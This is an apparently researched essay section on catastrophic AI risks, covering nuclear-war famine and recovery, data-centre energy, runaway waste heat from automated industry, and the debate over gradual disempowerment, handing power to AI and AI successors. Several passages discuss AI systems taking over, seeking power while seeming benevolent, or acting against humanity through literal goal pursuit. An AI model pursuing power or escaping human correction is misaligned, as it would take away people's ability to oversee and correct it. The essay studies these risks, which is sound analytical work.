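Famine might be the deadliest effect of a large nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and block sunlight for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the consequences in the journal *Nature Food*, using models of the climate, crops and fisheries. The table shows three of their six scenarios, with soot in millions of tonnes.

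| Soot | War | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 | India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | The United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Three to four years after the largest war, the world's crops would provide about 90% fewer calories. Australia and New Zealand would do much better than most countries, partly because the cold would harm their wheat less.

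Critics doubt that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a nuclear explosion in detail and found that most of the smoke stayed too low to cool the climate for long. Alan Robock and other nuclear-winter researchers replied that the simulated area had too little to burn to represent a dense city. Evidence from past fires is also mixed. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 did not rise high enough to cause the global cooling that some scientists had feared, but smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 reached the stratosphere. Xia and colleagues took their soot amounts from earlier work, so the accuracy of their famine estimates depends on those amounts.

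The estimates also assume that countries stop trading food and adapt only in limited ways. Researchers connected with the nonprofit Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters have argued that hardier crops, farmed seaweed and sugar made from wood, together with continued trade, could in principle feed everyone even in the worst scenario. Governments that had just fought a nuclear war might not manage this. But Xia and colleagues left out radiation, damage to the ozone layer and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would make the famine worse. A death toll in the billions seems possible but far from certain.

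### Could survivors rebuild?

Even the worst of these scenarios leaves roughly a billion people alive, and the RAND team also expected survivors if every warhead in the world went off. So whether a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe depends mostly on whether those survivors could rebuild.

There are good reasons for optimism about recovery after a nuclear war. Survivors would inherit domesticated crops, libraries and cities full of refined metal, none of which the first farmers had. People in different parts of the world invented agriculture independently, which suggests it wasn't a fluke. Some countries in the Southern Hemisphere might keep working governments and universities throughout. Hiroshima regained its pre-bomb population in little more than a decade, but the rest of Japan helped it, and survivors of a nuclear war would have much less outside help.

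The main worry about rebuilding industry is energy. Britain industrialised with coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of the world's most accessible coal and oil. Survivors might have to use hydroelectric power or charcoal, which some Brazilian ironworks still use. This would probably slow them down, but it is hard to show that it would stop them for ever. A delay of a thousand years would be terrible for the people who lived through it, but it would not destroy most of humanity's long-term potential.

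A disaster after the war might do more lasting damage than the war itself. Survivors could face new wars or epidemics before they had recovered, and a brutal regime that controlled the remaining food might rebuild industry without restoring freedom. These possibilities make recovery uncertain, but they don't make permanent failure the most likely result. The case that military AI could cause a global catastrophe seems considerably stronger than the case that it could cause an existential one.

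### Small risks over many years

A low risk in any one year can become large if it continues. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the chance of such a war were 1% each year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 39%. At 2% each year, it would be about 64%. So if AI doubled a small yearly risk, it would greatly increase the risk over a lifetime, even though hardly anybody would notice the change from one year to the next.

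Nobody knows the true yearly chance of nuclear war. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. If the yearly chance had been 1%, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been 46%. At 2%, it would have been 21%. Both rates are compatible with what happened, as are much lower ones. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets a "Doomsday Clock" to show how close it thinks humanity is to disaster, which is a judgement rather than a measured probability. According to AI Frontiers' sceptical essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, fear of AI in nuclear decisions helped to move the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, its closest ever.

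Uncertainty about the yearly chance of war also lowers the estimated risk over several decades. If the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is 1%, but the chance of war over 50 years is about 33%, compared with 39% if the yearly chance were known to be 1%. The risk could also fall if governments learned from near misses or agreed on better safeguards.

To estimate the risk of existential catastrophe, we have to multiply the risk of war by the chance that humanity never recovers. Counting only the first war, the 50-year figures of 39% and 64% would become about 2% and 3% if that chance were 5%, or about 20% and 32% if it were 50%.

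## The case that AI-driven growth could ruin the environment

Nuclear winter would last for years, but industry could damage the environment in peacetime and for much longer. The most common environmental complaint about AI is that it uses a lot of electricity and water, which worsens existing problems. A more radical claim is that a largely automated economy could grow until Earth no longer suited people. AI-designed interventions in the climate or in living things might also go badly wrong.

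There is good evidence about AI's use of electricity and water, but the harm is much too small to be existential. Runaway industrial growth could cause existential harm, but hardly anyone has studied it, and the argument that it could rests mostly on blog posts and simple calculations.

### What data centres use now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That total includes data centres that mostly store files or stream films. Electricity use by those that specialise in AI grew by 50%. The world used 28,600 TWh that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) gives a lower estimate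 of 447 TWh for data centres in 2025 and a forecast of 565 TWh for 2026.

Data centres emit about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, out of 41.6 billion tonnes worldwide, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The IEA's main projection for 2035 is about 350 million tonnes, but in an earlier presentation the IEA (2025) said emissions could reach 500 million.

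| Data centres | Amount | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.7% of electricity |
| Electricity, 2030 (projected) | 950 TWh | About 3% of electricity |
| Carbon dioxide, recent | 180 million tonnes | 0.4% of emissions |
| Carbon dioxide, 2035 (main projection) | 350 million tonnes | About 2% of emissions from electricity |
| Carbon dioxide, 2035 (high estimate) | 500 million tonnes | 1.5% of emissions from energy |

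Data centres' carbon dioxide emissions depend on where their electricity comes from. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports newer IEA forecasts in which their electricity use doubles to about 1,000 TWh by 2030 but their emissions rise by only 70%. By then, gas would supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal would supply nearly half in China, and renewables would supply around 70% in the European Union.

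Data centres also use water, both for cooling and at the power stations that supply them. In 2025 the IEA estimated that this came to about 560 billion litres a year. That is about 0.01% of the roughly 4,000 trillion litres people take each year from rivers, lakes and aquifers, though a large data centre can still be a serious problem in a dry district.

The energy AI needs for a given task is falling by at least a factor of ten each year, according to the IEA. If a simple AI text query replaced every ordinary internet search, those queries would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people are also giving AI harder tasks. Generating video, or having an AI agent carry out a long piece of work, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

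AI could also save energy, for example by helping factories waste less. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use, if companies overcome obstacles such as a shortage of digital skills. That is nearly four times the 950 TWh (3.4 exajoules) the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. But the IEA thinks AI-driven economic growth could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which might cancel out the savings. And when something takes less energy, people often do more of it because it has become cheaper.

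None of this is close to an existential catastrophe. If data centres emitted 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide every year for a century, they would emit 50 billion tonnes in all. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, estimates that each trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so these emissions would make a serious problem slightly worse by adding about 0.02°C. *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026) reports that the IEA thinks the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, although global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025.

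### Industry that doesn't need breathable air

The existential version of the argument is that the economy could stop needing people. In the "production web" story, Andrew Critch imagined automated companies destroying the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't. He returned to the idea in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), which divides industries by whom they serve. The "machine economy" consists of the industries needed to build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, manufacturing, utilities and freight. The "human economy" serves people but not machines, and includes health care, farming, education and looking after the environment.

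At present a company that poisons a city also poisons its own workers and customers. A fully automated company that sold only to other automated companies would lose nothing by doing so, unless someone made it pay for the damage. Economists call the harm a business does to others an externality. In Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch already considered externalities from competing AI systems and their owners the most likely source of existential risk.

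Critch sees about a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first human-level AI systems and die out as a result. He sees another 50% chance that people survive that period but gradually hand over the Earth to AI, and then die out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. In most of these cases, he expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. He doesn't work out how much pollution there would be or how it would kill everyone, so the 50% is better read as a measure of his worry than as an estimate of environmental risk.

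Critch thinks obedient AI wouldn't solve the problem, because some people, whom he calls "successionists", would knowingly use it to build an economy without humans. Some would be greedy or short-sighted, some would hate humanity, and others would see AI systems as humanity's children. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he believes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals.

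This is weak evidence of what those developers would do. It is much easier to tell a colleague that humanity doesn't deserve to survive than to help make your own city unliveable, and the other 90–99% of people would have strong reasons to stop you. Critch answers that successionists would gain power as the economy changed, because they would be the ones willing to change it.

A different objection, from a reader of Critch's post, is that technology advanced enough to run the whole economy without people would also make it easy to kill everyone, so someone would probably do that, on purpose or by accident, well before pollution did. If so, Critch may still be right that such an economy is dangerous, even though pollution would not be the cause of death.

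Critch's examples also differ in plausibility. Burning all known fossil fuel would use up at most a few per cent of the oxygen in the air, so suffocation seems unlikely. Industry could more plausibly take the land or overheat the planet.

### The waste-heat sum

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. People use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), and Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres, so the heat comes to:

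20 trillion W ÷ 510 trillion m² ≈ 0.04 W/m²

This is far too little to affect the global climate. But a hundredfold rise in energy use would bring it to about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the extra heat Earth would retain if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp 2023) gives the IPCC's likely range for warming from such a doubling as 2.5–4°C.

If energy use grows by a fraction *g* each year, the number of years it takes to rise a hundredfold is:

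ln(100) / ln(1 + *g*)

That is about 156 years at 3% growth and about 18 years at 30%. The table adds a thousandfold rise.

| Energy use | Waste heat | Time at 3% growth | Time at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.04 W/m² | – | – |
| 100 times today's | 4 W/m² | 156 years | 18 years |
| 1,000 times today's | 40 W/m² | 234 years | 26 years |

Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and a thousandfold rise in energy use would add waste heat equal to about a sixth of that. Most of the planet would almost certainly become too hot for people to live on. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach this level only eight or nine years after its waste heat matched the heating effect of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide.

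This calculation applies to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the Earth, such as nuclear power or sunlight that satellites collect and beam down. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. But a solar farm produces an average of perhaps 10 watts per square metre of land, so a hundredfold rise in energy use would need about 200 million square kilometres of panels. Earth has only about 150 million square kilometres of land, so a solar-powered economy of that size might not overheat the planet, but it would leave no room for farms.

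World energy use has usually grown by 2–3% a year, far short of 30%, and the IEA estimates that AI-driven growth could add only 1–4% to energy demand by 2035. But the IEA mostly considers AI that makes office workers in rich countries more productive. Much faster growth would need machines that build more machines. *The industrial explosion* describes how this might begin, with AI directing human workers so well that ordinary ones become about as productive as the best, probably before fully automated robot factories exist.

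Physical bottlenecks might slow growth a great deal. The IEA reports that companies building data centres already struggle to get grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips. Industry could also move into space, where there is far more sunlight and waste heat wouldn't warm the Earth. So growth could continue for a very long time without ruining the planet, if someone made sure that it happened away from Earth.

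### Would people stop it in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated how many people an AI takeover would kill, thinks it at least somewhat plausible that explosive industrial growth would do extreme environmental damage. But he doubts that people would still fail to coordinate by the time industry was literally boiling the oceans, because extinction would be bad for nearly everyone, including factory owners, and people would notice the danger in advance.

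He is surely right about literal boiling. Boiling the oceans away would take more than five thousand years at a thousand times today's energy use, even if none of the heat escaped into space. But the Earth would become unliveable long before that. People would have to act earlier, when warming was only very bad, and they already have some experience of needing to act on warming.

Societies have a mixed record of responding to environmental warnings. Kemp mentions a 1988 conference in Toronto that ranked the dangers of climate change second only to global nuclear war. If emissions did peak in 2025, they kept rising for 37 years after that warning. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would rise about 16,000-fold in the same time. A response as slow as the one to climate change could be good enough at 3% growth, but it would come far too late at 30%.

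People might react faster to waste heat than they did to greenhouse gases. It would be easy to measure and would come from a fairly small number of enormous industrial sites instead of billions of cars and boilers. If only two or three countries had such industry, an agreement between them might be enough. Those countries would also have better technology and advice than governments had in 1988.

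Competition could still prevent an agreement. A country that expanded its industry would get all the output but share the heat with the whole world, and a country that held back might be weaker than its rivals within a year or two. Governments that expected to fight each other might accept a hotter planet to avoid losing a war.

People could also have lost the power to stop it. In one version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, some people ask their governments to shut down the automated companies. The governments find that they could do this only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so they don't act.

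This second reply to Greenblatt is stronger, but it makes environmental ruin a consequence of disempowerment. People who had lost control of their economy might die from pollution, heat or hunger, which they would probably have prevented if they were still in control. So we shouldn't simply add the two risks together, because the chance of disempowerment already includes most of the chance of environmental ruin. Only ruin caused by competition alone, with people still in charge, would be a separate danger.

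### Interventions that go wrong

AI might also damage the environment through an attempt to repair it. The best-studied proposal for deliberately changing the climate is to put particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. Kemp thinks this is the cheapest, most likely and riskiest form of climate engineering. It might well do less harm than the warming it prevented, but if a war or pandemic stopped the programme, decades' worth of warming would arrive within years.

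People could make this mistake without AI, but AI could make it more likely. A system that was very good at climate modelling might recommend a plan too complicated for anyone to check. The plan might meet its target for average temperature but shift the rains that farmers in some countries depend on, and nobody could test it at full scale beforehand. But better models could also warn people against a bad plan, and small trials could reveal some of the problems.

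An intervention is much more dangerous if people can't undo it. Reflective particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so people could stop adding them, though they would have to accept the warming that followed. Something that reproduces and spreads might be impossible to remove.

In *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, the philosopher and historian Torres (2022) calls superintelligence an environmental risk because it could destroy the whole biosphere, not just humanity. Torres worries mainly about unintended consequences. For example, a superintelligence with the goal of world peace might destroy all life, since that would end war. If someone added a rule against this, it might put everyone into suspended animation instead, and Torres doubts that anyone could ever complete the list of rules.

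This assumes a system that takes its instructions absurdly literally, as does Thorstad's example of giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it adds little to the argument for a takeover. But Torres is right that other species would have as much to lose as we do.

### Could ecological ruin be permanent?

Kemp says we don't know whether ecological breakdown could cause human extinction. No comprehensive scientific assessment of the question exists, and neither the IPCC nor the equivalent body for biodiversity addresses it directly. IPCC reports also contain little about extreme warming. Fewer than 10% of their mentions of temperature rise concern 3°C or more, although over 60% of the IPCC authors who answered one survey expected at least that much by 2100.

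Existing estimates of the risk are mostly individual judgements. The writer Mark Lynas concluded that 4°C of warming could threaten a global collapse and that 5–6°C or more could lead to human extinction. Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The philosopher William MacAskill found it hard to see how climate change could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Kemp complains that Ord and MacAskill replaced a hard question with an easier one. Ord asked whether warming would make the entire Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether it would make large-scale farming impossible, but people could die out without either happening. Kemp finds Lynas the most convincing because Lynas relies on what happened during past periods of extreme warming.

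Waste heat from a hundredfold rise in energy use would add 2.5–4°C to the warming that is already likely. With the IEA's 2.4°C, the total would be roughly 5–6°C. Kemp cites a 2021 study that found 5.2°C of warming would probably cause a mass extinction. That would be a global catastrophe, but humans are unusually adaptable and already live from the Arctic to the Sahara. A society that could increase its energy use a hundredfold could also grow food indoors, if people still controlled enough of that energy.

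Scientists have also considered a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the oceans evaporate. In 2009 the IPCC reported that human activities had virtually no chance of causing one. Some newer models make Kemp less sure, but he still considers it highly unlikely. The IPCC was not considering an economy that added 40 watts of heat per square metre, so its conclusion doesn't cover the most extreme growth.

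Kemp doubts that any single hazard would kill everyone, and he thinks a society's condition matters as much as the size of the shock. The Maya city of Caracol went through two similar droughts. It survived the first with few signs of breakdown, but the second coincided with a lasting crisis, apparently because the city was by then unequal and at war.

His scenario for how extinction might happen begins in 2075, when the world has warmed by 4°C, partly because AI used more energy than people expected. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying reflective particles into the atmosphere, which worsens international tensions. Nuclear war breaks out, and the nuclear winter ends the spraying. A few billion survivors then face 4.5°C of warming within decades, along with new pandemics and an escaped strain of smallpox. They can't rebuild the industry they need, and the last woman dies in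 New Zealand.

Kemp calls this scenario speculative, and it would take a lot of bad luck. Billions of people survive the war, and every group of survivors then has to fail, including any that live far from the fighting and avoid the diseases. The scenario is more useful as a reminder that environmental damage can make it harder to recover from another disaster. If a war has a 5% chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects in today's climate, the chance could be quite a bit higher on a planet that was already 4°C warmer and short of fish and farmland.

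Environmental damage can also be permanent without being an existential catastrophe. Kemp expects about 2°C of warming to destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, and cooling back to today's temperatures would not restore it to its present state. Future generations would lose coastlines and cities, but they could still build a good civilisation further inland. Carbon dioxide would keep warming the planet for thousands of years after people stopped emitting it, whereas machines stop producing waste heat as soon as someone switches them off. Waste heat could therefore ruin the Earth permanently only if people were unable to switch the machines off or had died out.

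## The case that these dangers are overstated or acceptable

Two groups think that writers on gradual disempowerment, AI-backed dictatorship and similar dangers worry too much. Sceptics expect AI to change society slowly enough for people to keep control of it. Others accept that humans may lose power but think the result could be good, or at least better than the alternatives. Evidence about the pace of AI matters a great deal to the sceptics' argument but much less to the second group's, because whether it is good to hand power to machines does not depend on how long the handover takes.

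### AI as a normal technology

The best-known sceptics are Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

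*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that a new AI method affects society only after several slow steps. Someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Better models speed up only the start of this process. The guide's examples are that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's more capable "thinking" models nearly a year after their release, and that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

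Narayanan and Kapoor also think society will have many chances to intervene, because AI does harm when people deploy it rather than when a laboratory builds it. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They say drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

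Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they give no probabilities. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe could agree with them about the median and still want strong precautions. Slow adoption is also compatible with gradual disempowerment. *ai is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first without being like those of earlier technologies such as electricity, which never took over decisions about its own use.

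Some institutions also adopt AI quickly even when mistakes can kill people. On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces were already using Maven to help find targets.

### Jobs and forecasts as tests

Software engineering is a good test of the argument, because AI is very capable at it and few regulations slow its adoption. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examine several well-publicised layoffs that companies or journalists had attributed to AI, and find other explanations, such as pandemic overhiring or pressure from an investor. Since March 2025, companies reporting mass layoffs in New York State have had to say whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, and that company accounted for 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs.

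Companies may not want to tick that box. The essay also notes that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring, which layoff figures don't capture. So the figures are good evidence that AI caused no wave of layoffs up to mid-2026, but weak evidence about whether employers will need fewer people.

The more important claim is that engineers still have jobs because building is only part of their work. They also have to decide what to build, and then deliver something that works for its users. AI has sped up the building, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that deciding and delivering will resist automation however capable models become. That seems right as long as customers and managers want a person to answer for the result. It is less clear why they would still want one if AI systems became better at judging what users needed.

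To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems had since taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest. But Ben Wilson, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals had been far ahead in spring 2025. A tie is consistent with the prediction, but the prediction will have failed if the bots pull clearly ahead over the next year or two.

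### How the sceptics have responded to 2026

AI has improved very quickly this year. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarises a November report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, though with substantial uncertainty. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly by next year.

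Salvaggio is less convinced, pointing out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report, redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI research within a few years, but in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) he doubts that this will make them dramatically different in nature. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of an explosive software-driven speed-up within three years at 10–20%, which is still too high to ignore. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, put it above 50%.

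Fast progress in the laboratory doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who never said that progress would stall. But they have changed their emphasis. In their 2025 guide, they said their framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said it would hold "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He added that he wasn't very worried about this.

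In September Narayanan still thought that limits outside the laboratory would prevent self-improvement from leading to superintelligence. He also expected people to keep doing the work that connects one automated task to the next, which would slow everything down. He called this human bottleneck "a good thing" because it gives people regular opportunities to oversee what AI is doing. That balance could break if AI research became a closed loop without people, so he suggested that regulators target closed loops.

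Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in a test of open-ended research, which suggests that AI can't yet do the whole job of a researcher. But they also say that institutions need "serious reforms" to keep serving their purpose. On this view, society will adapt if people work hard at it, which is much less reassuring than a claim that it will adapt anyway.

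The sceptics' argument is strongest against a sudden takeover and weakest against a gradual loss of control. If people keep control because they are a bottleneck, competition gives every company and army a reason to remove them. Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some bottlenecks, such as slow drug testing, with good reason. But society would have to remove only the bottlenecks that merely cause delay and keep those that preserve control, and competition won't ensure that it does.

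### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already doing. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and researchers can study only so many problems. Rules for a hypothetical superintelligence might also make present problems worse. For example, banning openly released models could make AI less transparent and help a few companies monopolise it.

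Richards and colleagues also thought extinction very unlikely, because AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. They argued that a superintelligence would want to keep people alive, just as people want to keep plants that produce oxygen. They acknowledged that this would stop being true once machines could do all that work, but they expected the change to take a long time and give plenty of warning. Robots do still lag behind. Erdil, for example, forecasts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

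Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, regards the apocalyptic talk of AI company bosses as misdirection, because they describe the danger as though they were only watching it and someone else should prevent it. But their warnings can still be true even if they are self-serving, and many people who give the same warning, including MIRI's staff, want to stop the companies from building superintelligence at all.

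Some direct evidence suggests that ordinary people can worry about both kinds of harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three survey experiments with over 10,000 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments didn't measure how legislators divide their time, which was Richards and colleagues' main concern.

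The complaint is also much weaker against the slower dangers. Richards and colleagues wanted people to focus more on mass surveillance, manipulation, military misuse and an economy unsuited to AI. Those are the early stages of totalitarianism, accidental war and gradual disempowerment, so anyone who took their advice would already be working on these dangers.

### Barnett and the aristocrats

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, accepts that humans may lose most of their relative power. He argues that they could still prosper in a world run mostly by AI systems, even if those systems had different goals, and compares them to aristocrats during the industrial revolution. Kulveit and colleagues use the English aristocracy as a warning that owners can lose control, but Barnett stresses that although aristocrats became less powerful as others grew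 rich, many of them lived better than their ancestors had, and almost everyone else gained too.

People whose labour was worthless could still own land, businesses and shares, and live on the income, as retired people do now. Barnett thinks the law could protect them. Any one person is already helpless against the rest of humanity, but doesn't usually live in fear of it.

One objection is that AI systems would invest better than people and end up owning nearly everything. Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth and earn 5% a year, while AI systems start with 1% and earn 15%, and everyone reinvests everything. These rates are invented, but they make both sides' points:

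| Years | People's share of wealth | People's wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 51% | 11 times |
| 100 | 1% | 130 times |

After a century people are 130 times richer but own only a tiny share of total wealth. Whether they live well depends partly on whether AI systems outbid them for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

The bigger problem is that the law might stop protecting them. English aristocrats kept their property and seats in Parliament because they lived among people who relied on the same laws and often wanted to marry into their families. Employers also still needed human workers, so society had to keep meeting human needs. French aristocrats after 1789 and Russian ones after 1917 did much worse. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Indigenous nations and broke many of them once it was strong enough.

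Barnett could reply that AI systems with property of their own would want everyone's property to be secure. They might, but they could also write laws that protected only themselves. The comparison shows that losing relative power needn't be a disaster, but it gives much less reason to expect that people would stay safe after losing nearly all their power.

### Rule by benevolent AI

Some people would go further and deliberately put AI in charge, an idea its critics call "handoverism". They argue that human governments start wars, take bribes and neglect people who can't vote for them, while an AI system wiser and kinder than any politician might do none of this. They also argue that handover would avoid the danger of whoever controlled a superintelligence becoming a dictator.

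In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts how an employee of a large AI company told him he expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. The employee said this wasn't his preferred outcome, but "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go", and it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and had already found such views common there.

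Her essay is decent evidence that some developers think this way, but it rests on personal conversations with people she doesn't name, so it doesn't show how many do. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites her estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but that figure is an impression, not a survey result. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports handover. Williams doubts him, partly because of what other Anthropic leaders have said.

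Teslo also discusses the writer Scott Alexander, who seems to favour letting a godlike AI choose its own direction once people are satisfied that it is fully aligned. They could simply ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could be satisfied of that, which is a fair question because a system seeking power would have good reason to seem benevolent. She also asks when most of humanity would get to consent.

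Even a benevolent AI that people couldn't remove would have the same flaw as a kind dictator, because nobody could correct a mistake it didn't recognise. A wise AI might understand this and let people overrule or replace it. But then people would still have the final say, which would be closer to hiring an excellent civil service than to handing over control of the world.

Self-government may also matter in itself. Kwame Nkrumah's newspaper in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, carried the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquility", and few people today think that better British administrators would have met his objection. Someone who judges the future only by how happy its inhabitants are can accept a permanent benevolent ruler, but such a ruler is harder to accept for someone who thinks that a good life includes a share in deciding how to live. A permanent handover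 would be an existential catastrophe by the Sienickis' definition even if everybody were rich, whereas under Ord's definition it would depend on how much of a good future was lost.

The most practical argument for handing control to AI is that the alternatives are worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes the idea but thinks every other plan for a world with superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. Tom Davidson and Ryan Greenblatt are more hopeful that people with aligned AI could keep control, in which case nobody would have to choose between benevolent rule by AI and ruin.

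### AI successors

A few people would be content for humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Teslo quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humanity "an intermediary step" and suggests that creating our successors might be our purpose. Teslo adds that Elon Musk has called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a success for a "biological bootloader", meaning a species whose role is to start something greater.

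The philosopher Derek Shiller gives a more careful argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). If people could create artificial beings whose lives were much better than humans', those beings would make better use of the Earth's limited resources. It might then be right for humanity to die out and make room for them. This argument is hard to dismiss for anyone who thinks welfare matters equally whoever has it. Barnett also thinks AI systems may have interests that count morally, and compares them to children who grow up and pursue their own goals. But he wants this to happen peacefully and lawfully, with humans still around.

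Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious. If they can't, a galaxy full of them would contain nobody to enjoy it, and humanity would have given up everything without benefiting anyone. Competition might also produce successors that were good at acquiring resources but had no other good qualities, so people who want worthy successors have as much reason as anyone to prevent an uncontrolled handover.

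Even if AI successors would be valuable, it doesn't follow that they should replace humans. Parents can be proud of their children without wanting the children to replace them. The universe is also large enough for both. In Bales's example, people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way, so the AI systems give up almost nothing. Shiller's argument is strongest where resources are so scarce that one group must give way to the other, and a civilisation that could spread to the stars would be very far from such scarcity.

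## Would aligned AI prevent gradual disempowerment?

Some people would willingly hand power to AI, but most would presumably rather keep it. The main dispute among people who take AI risk seriously is whether those who want to keep power could do so. Could humanity still lose control of its future even if every AI system faithfully served whoever controlled it, told that person the truth and never sought power for itself?

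Few people in this dispute deny that most people could lose power even if AI is aligned. If a few hundred people own the AI systems, those systems can serve their owners perfectly and ignore everyone else. The two sides disagree about whether the owners and rulers would lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues think they could. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, and Ryan Greenblatt think this is unlikely.

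### Why some humans might stay in control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is a set of rough notes that Davidson wrote after spending a couple of days on the argument. He discusses the economy, culture and the state in turn.

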